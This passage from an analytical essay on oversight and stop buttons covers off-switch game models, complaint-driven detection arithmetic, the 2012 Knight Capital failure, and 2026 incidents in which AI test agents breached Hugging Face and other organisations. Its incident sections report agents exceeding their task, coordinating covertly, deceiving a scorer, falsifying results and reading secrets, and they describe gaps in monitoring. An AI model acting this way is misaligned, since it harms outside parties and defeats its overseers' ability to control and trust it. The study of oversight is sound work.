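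Without such information, a sensible person may decline to use a stop when it is needed. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket, which the floor operator cannot see. To her, the grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the grasp go ahead. Asking her first would reduce the payoff by 100, and she would still say yes unless she treated the question as evidence of danger. If she doesn't, the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load falls.

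Going ahead is the right choice given what the operator knows, so she isn't being careless. She would have overseen the grasp if she had thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%, but she couldn't have learned from any rule about how alert to be that the bracket had given way. In Tong's model, the failure disappears if both sides understand in advance that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, because she can then infer the hazard from its asking. An alert could inform the clerk in the same way if it fired only when a letter demanded more than the rent account shows, rather than for every letter.

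### Stopping after a complaint

A clerk who knows nothing about the letters on Monday may learn something by Thursday, which gives her stop button a value it doesn't have when there is only one decision. Suppose the office again considers rates of 1% and 3% equally likely, and plans to send 400 letters a day for 100 working days. If it had to commit to the whole scheme, it would lose 800 on average over the 40,000 letters. If it learns the rate after ten days and can then stop, it loses 80 on average in those ten days and gains 8,820 on average over the rest. The ability to stop is worth this much only because the office learns the rate.

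In an office where nobody reads the letters, that information will probably come from complaints. Let *N* be the number of letters a day and *p* the share that are harmful. Each harmful letter has a probability *d* of leading to a complaint, and the office stops the scheme *L* days after sending the first letter that does. On average, the office sends 1/*d* harmful letters up to and including that one, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. It sends another *pNL* during the delay. The expected number of harmful letters before the stop is therefore

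1/*d* + *pNL*

If the office sends 400 letters a day and 1% are harmful, it sends four harmful letters a day. Each has a 5% chance of drawing a complaint, so the first complaint comes after about 20 harmful letters, or five days. The scheme then runs for three more days and sends another 12, for a total of about 32.

| Change from the original case | Harmful letters up to the one that leads to a complaint | Harmful letters during the delay | Total |
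|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Half of harmful letters lead to a complaint | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 1% of harmful letters lead to a complaint | 100 | 12 | 112 |
| The delay is one day | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| The office sends 4,000 letters a day | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| 3% of letters are harmful | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| 0.1% of letters are harmful | 20 | 1.2 | 21.2 |

Buying a more accurate model slows the harm but doesn't reduce the number of harmful letters the office sends before one leads to a complaint. At an error rate of 0.1%, it still sends 20 on average, over 50 days. Making the errors easier to spot, for example by printing the rent calculation on each letter, reduces the number. In a system that produces output very quickly, most of the harm happens before the office answers the complaint, so it would gain more by answering the phone sooner.

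Tong's operator would learn of a problem much sooner than the clerk. If the shelf is unsound, she has a 90% chance of seeing the stack topple or an item drop, and neither happens when the shelf is sound. It would take her about 1.1 hazardous grasps on average, compared with 20 letters for the clerk. But the first accident may already do serious harm.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that letters go out in a steady stream. Neither is true if a software update puts a wrong figure in every letter, because the office then sends many harmful letters before anyone opens one. Counting letters also makes sense only if the harm is reversible. If a mistaken eviction notice could lead a tenant to give up her home, the office needs to review eviction notices before sending them.

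The formula also assumes that the first complaint leads to a stop. If the staff treat the first two complaints as isolated mistakes and act only on the third, the expected number of harmful letters rises from 32 to 72. Complaints help even less if nobody reads them. The trading firm Knight Capital could have stopped its system in 2012, but its warnings went unread. AI laboratories also took time to detect harm from their own test runs in 2026.

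But the staff could have a good reason to hesitate. If 1% of letters are harmful, the scheme is still worth 0.49 a letter, so ending it for good after one complaint would usually do more harm than good, unless the office used the pause to find the fault. The staff also can't infer much about the rate of harmful letters from one complaint. Complaints would arrive about every five days at a 1% rate and about every day and a half to two days at 3%, so somebody has to count them for long enough to tell the difference.

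If *d* is zero, 1/*d* has no finite value and the stop never comes. The office keeps sending four harmful letters a day, or about 1,000 in a working year, although the button would have worked on any of those days. For particular kinds of error, *d* is quite possibly zero. A tenant who gets a letter saying that she doesn't qualify for a rent reduction may have no reason to doubt it. If other tenants complain about wrong sums, the office will correct the sums, and may then take the lack of further complaints as a sign that the letters are right.

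### Patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether an overseer can rely on complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted two ways the US Congress could oversee government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the article describe this approach as centralized, active, direct and costly, and list tasks such as reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a fire alarm, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and report what they find.

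Bawn (1994) explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that McCubbins and Schwartz used the idea to argue that Congress might control agencies even though it appeared to put little effort into monitoring them. The head of housing could similarly defend the unread letters by saying that 400 tenants a day check them, even though nobody in the office does. This is a serious defence if tenants can recognize errors and the office acts on what they report. He can also make errors easier to report by putting a direct phone number on each letter, much as Congress can make an agency easier to access for the groups it wants to help.

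However, the people who raise an alarm are those the decision affects, and Bawn points out that their reports aren't necessarily credible. A tenant who owes £600 may dispute the debt whether or not the letter is right. Drawing on a model by Lupia and McCubbins, Bawn says a report can be more believable if the person went to some trouble or expense to make it, would face a penalty for lying, or is known to want the same thing as the overseer. Disputes about sums are fairly easy to settle because the office can check the rent account. If the complaint is that a letter was needlessly threatening, someone has to judge whether it was, which may add days to the delay.

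Complaints also give the office a biased sample of its errors. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, examined how uneven flows of outside information lead to uneven political control. Tenants whom the office charges too much have a reason to complain, but those it charges too little may keep quiet until it asks for the arrears. Some tenants also complain less than others, perhaps because they read English poorly or fear their landlord. If 5% of harmful letters lead to complaints across all tenants, but the errors fall mainly on people who complain only 1% of the time, the office will send nearly 100 harmful letters, on average, before it hears of one.

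In Bawn's account, fire alarms may also make an agency behave better, because it expects complaints and wants to avoid them. This benefit mostly doesn't carry over to the letters. The housing office's model writes the same letter whether or not the tenant is likely to complain, so any deterrent effect has to work through the people who chose the model and set it up.

A patrol can catch errors that tenants never notice. An auditor who reads 50 letters every Friday has about a 39% chance of finding at least one harmful letter if 1% of letters are harmful, and about a 78% chance if 3% are. At the lower rate, she would find her first after about two and a half weeks on average, by which time the office would have sent about 50 harmful letters. The tenants in the original example would have stopped the scheme sooner, after 32, but the audit works even when *d* is zero.

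### When the system has a reason not to wait

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI assistant each observe part of the situation. The assistant then acts, waits for the human or switches itself off, as before, and both get the same payoff.

Garber and colleagues found that even with a perfectly rational human, the assistant may do better by sometimes acting without her. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0.

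| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 she should refuse, which is worth 0, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. On version 2.0 she should agree, because running it would be worth +2 on average. Each version occurs half the time, so the overall average is 1.

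Now suppose the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the version 2.0 code. The human still refuses on a version 1.0 system and agrees on a version 2.0 system. The four equally likely outcomes are now +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. The average improves because the assistant now runs the old code on the old system, which the human would have refused to allow. Running the old code on the new system does only a little harm. The human can also now infer from the assistant's waiting that it has the code that could crash an old computer.

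Garber and colleagues also proved that if one player's observations add nothing to what the other already knows, the better-informed player can make the decision alone without any loss. So the assistant can always let a human who knows everything it knows decide, but it never needs to wait for one who has nothing to add, such as a clerk who hasn't looked at the letters and knows nothing about the tenants. If the clerk knows that a tenant's flat flooded last week and that the landlord promised not to charge for it, she has something to add, but she has to read that tenant's letter to use it.

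Giving the human more information can make the assistant wait for her less often. Garber and colleagues describe a version of the file example with three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the assistant always waits for her under the best plan. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for it to wait for only one of the two types of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets to decide less often. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less often, and so can letting it send more messages, unless it can send enough to describe everything it has observed.

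More information never lowers the average payoff if the two players coordinate perfectly, but it can if the human doesn't consider what the assistant's waiting implies. Garber and colleagues consider the second case more realistic, and cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand took their reasoning about each other only one or two steps. So an office that puts more information on its clerk's screen can't assume that her decisions will improve or that her share of the control will grow.

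### What the idealization leaves out

Both off-switch models assume that the system's goal is to serve the human. The robot waits because her answer helps it serve her, and a system with another goal might have no reason to wait. She would then have more need for a switch that the system can't disable, even if she understood its outputs poorly, though she would still need some sign of when to use it. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about, so a plan that avoids shutdown to maximize that payoff may still be bad.

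Neither model subtracts anything for the human's attention. In the housing office, reading every letter takes most of a working day. In the 1% case, a reader who catches 80% of the harmful letters adds 0.4 of the value of a good letter for each letter read. Reading is worthwhile only if the time spent on each letter is worth less than that, and for routine notices it may well be worth more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only one round and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn about *U* elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself. They also found that designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot less certain, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want becomes less useful.

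The values of +1, −50 and 0 for stopping are also assumptions, and changing any of them can change the clerk's best decision. Stopping may be worth less than 0, for example, because some tenants need notice of a rent increase or a repair and are worse off without it. If each unsent letter had a value of −0.6, the clerk would do better to let the letters go out even when 3% were harmful, because sending them would average −0.53 per letter.

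## Knight Capital in 2012: a stop available and warnings unread

The sooner the housing office stops its system after the first sign of harm, the fewer bad letters its tenants get. On August 1, 2012, people at the US trading firm Knight Capital saw within minutes that something was wrong, yet their software went on trading for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's software followed rules its programmers had written and contained no AI model.

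### An old function on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of this went through SMARS, an automated router that filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, had used a counter of shares traded to stop the smaller orders once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was full.

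In 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, which was to begin on August 1. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required one to.

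Knight's staff had put the router into service, though the SEC's order doesn't identify anyone who approved the installation. Customers' orders then set off the old code. Those customers had authorized 212 trades, each for a fixed number of shares, but nobody had authorized the trades that followed once those orders were filled.

### From 8:01 to about 10:15

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending the first warnings, e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The same faulty installation caused these e-mails, although they concerned a separate set of orders for trading before the opening.

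Nobody acted on the e-mails because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and its staff generally didn't read such messages. Anyone who opened one would also have needed to know that Power Peg should not have been running anywhere, but with that knowledge a single e-mail could have been enough. The SEC judged that Knight could have prevented the episode if it had made these messages part of its monitoring.

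At 9:30 seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those requests were complete, but this information never reached the router.

In the New York Times article *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) compared NYSE trading volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. Some Knight employees noticed the erratic orders in those first minutes and sent alarmed messages to managers. The exchange also contacted Knight, at about 9:35 according to unnamed people quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The excess volume peaked at 9:58 and had nearly disappeared by 10:15.

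By then the router had sent millions of orders for the 212 it had received. These led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. (The SEC's press release (2013) gives the figure as more than 4 million orders, but the SEC's order gives it as executions and mentions only "millions" of orders.) Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74.

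### Why the power to halt did not shorten the loss

It is unclear whether Knight had anything like a stop button. Market insiders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that trading firms typically have a simple command that halts trading at once, and were bewildered that nobody at Knight had used one. The SEC complained that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, which implies that they could. The exchange could apparently disconnect Knight too. People quoted in Slashdot said that it called several times before deciding to cut Knight off, whereas the SEC wrote in its order only that Knight stopped sending orders. On either account, somebody could have halted the trading well before it ended.

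The detection delay was only a few minutes. For most of the 45 minutes, people who could have stopped the system, or could have told someone who could, knew that something was wrong. In the formula for harm before a stop, this time counts as much as time spent unaware.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Senior staff could see a very large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring tool also fell behind when volume was high and gave inaccurate reports. Staff went through eight sets of software before finding the fault, according to unnamed people quoted in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*. The 97 e-mails named both the router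 and the old function, but nobody used them in the search.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a reasonable guess, since going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update. But the new code had kept the flag from starting Power Peg on those servers, so removing it let more customer orders set off the old function. The SEC doesn't say when this happened or how much it added to the loss.

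Knight's staff had part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. They knew something was wrong but not how to repair the router, though they didn't need to know that to disconnect it. The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause afterwards would almost certainly have been better. In this respect they were in a much stronger position than the clerk.

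The SEC's order doesn't explain why Knight's staff waited. They may have hesitated to cut off a system that was also handling genuine orders, especially when they couldn't tell which system was at fault. Knight had no procedures for responding to serious problems, so someone had to decide under pressure how bad things must be before disconnecting the system.

Halting the router also left Knight holding the shares it had bought and owing those it had sold. Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC held to its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the campaign group Better Markets (2012). Financial Advisor's *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software* reported that the exchange cancelled only trades in six securities, made at prices at least 30% away from those at the start of trading. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount.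 Other investors had traded at prices that Knight's orders had moved. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Each firm must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

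The SEC explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) why it wanted automatic controls that act before an order reaches the market. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also wanted firms to measure their exposure by orders sent, because waiting to count completed trades would be too slow.

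Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped the router.

| Control at Knight | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the best price on offer (9.5%) | It did not limit the number of orders, and it did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, such as the 212 |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed |
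| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders |
| A tool for monitoring positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits |
| Automatic shutdown when losses passed a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

An automatic block at the $2 million limit would probably have taken effect within the first minute or two, even though trading built up gradually. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. Because Knight had no such block, somebody had to look at the monitor, remember the limit and notice that the account had passed it.

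The SEC also found failures in how Knight reviewed and certified its controls. When Knight assessed its controls for the new rule, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The certificate should have said that its controls and procedures did comply, but he didn't notice the drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error, and all eight believed Knight was complying.

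Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was small next to the trading loss, which had already hurt the firm's shareholders. The shares fell as low as $2.27 that August, from as high as $14 less than a year before, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). The firm was clearly accountable for its trades, but that did not lead anyone to open the e-mails.

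### Limits as a partial substitute for reading

An automatic limit works even when nobody is paying attention or has found the cause. If SMARS had stopped at $2 million, the staff could have spent the rest of the morning searching the software without adding to the loss. Somebody would still have had to read the messages and records to decide when it was safe to restart.

A limit catches only what someone has specified. Knight's price cap worked as written, but the problem was the number of orders. An order to sell 100 shares could also pass every check on price, size and total exposure even if the customer had wanted to buy them.

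People tend to guard against the particular failure they have just seen. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

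The SEC suggested a more general check, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. This covers unforeseen faults. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next order is wrong, whatever caused it.

Limits also block legitimate activity. While the SEC was drafting the rule, some firms objected that blocking duplicate orders could reject genuine orders that merely looked alike. The SEC replied that firms could base their limits on each customer's usual trading pattern. A looser limit interrupts less business but allows more harm before it takes effect, so someone has to decide in advance how strict to make it. People who set limits for AI agents face the same choice.

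Some of the safeguards that would have helped Knight depended on its software being conventional. The fault had a definite location, so a second technician comparing the eight servers could have found it, and a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. The cause of a wrong figure in a language model's letter may have no such location, and one good letter in a test is weak evidence that the next will be good. The router's output also consisted of prices and quantities, which a program can compare exactly with what the customer asked for. A program can check the sum in a rent letter the same way, but it can't check the letter's tone or advice as easily. SMARS also could not work around a limit, whereas an AI agent that is blocked may try another route.

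Nobody opened the e-mails, there was no rule about when to disconnect, and the repair spread the fault. None of this depended on the type of software. A housing office whose model began writing bad letters after an update could make the same mistakes.

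## AI laboratory test runs in 2026 and how long detection took

Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but in July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to learn that agents in its tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were language models that could operate a computer and act on the results for days at a time. OpenAI had monitoring tools, staff on call and the power to end the tests, but it did not start ending them until July 19, six days after the attack was over.

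OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment except free use of its models. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own investigation from their review, so most of the evidence about which staff noticed what comes from OpenAI. The company had an interest in presenting its response well, but its report includes several unflattering admissions.

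### Who started the agents and what was watching them

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. On July 7, OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments after a short pause, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. Nobody authorized the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in an assigned target.

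A cybersecurity tool raised alerts about unusual activity on OpenAI's research computers, and on-call staff investigated them. OpenAI also had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but ran them mainly on models that its staff used for coding. For the test, it had switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the program that scored the test didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

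OpenAI was monitoring the machines, but it probably had little or nothing reading what these agents wrote. That writing would have been informative, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In a short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

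Many of them tried to deceive the scorer. They assumed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. Expecting a reader didn't stop them from cheating, which is a reason to doubt that the prospect of review alone would restrain such a system.

People could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues had. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one million tokens takes 50 hours to read. Even if every transcript had been that short, one reader would have needed 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

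The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of credits, and found that these agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. Automated reading can direct a person to the right passage, but it gives weaker assurance than careful human reading.

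### The warnings before July 11

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the July attack. Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On May 26, agents in a research run also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. In its account of these events, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone stopping a run.

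On June 27, the monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, but a hacking test produces a lot of activity that looks like an attack, so responders may have found it hard to tell whether the run was dangerous or the agents were just doing well on the test.

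The next alert came because the agents' activity overloaded the shared service on July 4 and it failed. Responders investigated on July 5, found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it rebuilt the service and fixed the weakness. Responders had come across the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

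The pause therefore addressed a software fault but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and by the next afternoon agents had set up a new message board. Stopping the runs had worked, but the people who restarted them apparently lacked the information that would have made them hesitate.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Responders did notice the June 27 alert and learned a good deal by investigating it, but they then advised letting the run continue, which is in one respect worse than missing the alert. At that point, though, they were dealing with activity inside OpenAI's own network, and no one had yet attacked Hugging Face's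 servers.

### Who noticed the attack

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Several of the company's security systems produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their priority as the attack developed, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the eventual detection to an AI system that sorts security data and linked the signals. The company shut the agents out on Monday, July 13.

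Hugging Face now knew about the harm, but it had no control over the runs and didn't know whose they were, so it couldn't complain directly to the operator. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it still couldn't identify the model responsible. OpenAI read the disclosure without recognizing its own agents. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

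Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the shared service. The activity came from agents extending their access to OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys.

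On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day.

The detection delay was about nine days from the first theft of data and about eleven days from July 9, when agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than two and a half days, so OpenAI's power to stop its runs gave Hugging Face no protection. In the formula for harm before a stop, all the harm happens when the delay is longer than the attack.

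If an alert had sounded when the first data left Hugging Face, and responders had again needed five and a half hours, they would have begun stopping the runs shortly after 10:00 that Saturday. That was about six hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a faster alert might have prevented the much deeper intrusion that followed.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, during the attack, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Nobody has established why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. If so, OpenAI's infrastructure interrupted the attack a day before Hugging Face did, but only by accident, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

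Before OpenAI published its report, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if the company had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them responsibly was in doubt. Later evidence makes this criticism more specific, because it shows that some staff had known for weeks that agents were behaving in unintended ways, but nobody acted on that knowledge to call a stop until the agents had attacked another company.

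### Other incidents

In another case, a laboratory's agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on June 18. The laboratory learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government was not informed until September 10. The time between August and September 10 is not part of the detection delay, because the laboratory already knew about the access and could stop its own system. But until the government was informed, it had little chance to check what the agent had done in its portal.

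Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Detection may have taken less time, since Anthropic may have investigated before disclosing the breaches.

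On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring by then. It may have detected this incident more quickly, but confirming that would require the times of the alert and the stop.

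| Incident | Start of run | First known outside effect | Detection | Detector | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research run, May | | May 26 | | | |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 7 | July 9 (Modal customer); July 11 (Hugging Face) | By July 13 at Hugging Face; July 20 at OpenAI | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring; OpenAI's responders, after an internal alert on July 19 | Hugging Face cut access on July 13; OpenAI began stopping runs on July 19 |
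| Australian Medicare portal | | June 18 | August | | |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 30 | | April | | | |
| OpenAI training run, September | | September 20 | | | OpenAI stopped the run |

The table leaves the May run's detection blank because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that saw forbidden internet access around May 26 had seen this run. The July row lists two detectors because the first company to notice couldn't stop the agents at their source.

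### What the laboratories halted

The laboratories stopped a great deal of work once they had reason to. By July 20, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. By July 23, staff reported shutting down all work with the model family that had driven most of the attack. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it.

In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training, evaluation and tool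 use by its most capable models.

Both companies paused a major training run even though rivals could use the lost time. These decisions are evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes use its power to stop. The pauses may well have prevented later harm, and they gave staff a chance to repair their safeguards before starting again.

But each halt came only after someone found out that something had gone wrong. Hugging Face needed someone to act within hours, whereas the large pauses followed days or weeks of investigation.

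OpenAI was also less able than the clerk to stop what it had started. The clerk can end her single run with one button, but OpenAI had many runs in different parts of its research systems, and responders had to find the relevant ones before ending them. On July 29, six days after the reported shutdown of the whole model family, OpenAI found and shut down one more version. The company has since said it is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task, which suggests that staff couldn't do this quickly in July.

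### How monitoring changed

OpenAI now wants chain-of-thought monitors on every run where a model has access to tools, and has already extended them to training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour.

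OpenAI also now expects the teams who receive a page to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff had investigated an alert and let the run continue. Under a rule like this, they would first have had to show that the alert was false, if it was serious enough to page them. OpenAI is still working out which behaviours require which response, and who has the authority to pause or restart a run.

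Even this timetable may be too slow once an attack has begun. The first data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on July 11, and the agents posted the company's production credentials on their message board at 05:04. If the monitors had raised an alert at 04:38, with half an hour to notify staff and another half-hour to assess it, staff might not have finished until 05:38. The monitors would do more good by catching what agents do before an attack. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

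That claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested the monitor against an incident it had already studied, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, a batch of 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, and staff who had dismissed 19 of them might not look closely at the next alarm.

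Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had happened over a weekend, and this change would help the company close its own systems sooner. It wouldn't help the company identify whose agents were attacking or stop them elsewhere.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged about a serious alert don't respond within a short time. Currently, the run continues by default.

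## Permission prompts in coding agents

OpenAI's test runs continued unless somebody ended them. Many coding agents instead pause before a command until the developer approves it, so a person has consented to every command that runs. She may have approved it without reading it, however. Most of the data on whether developers read the commands they approve comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

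### One request, many commands

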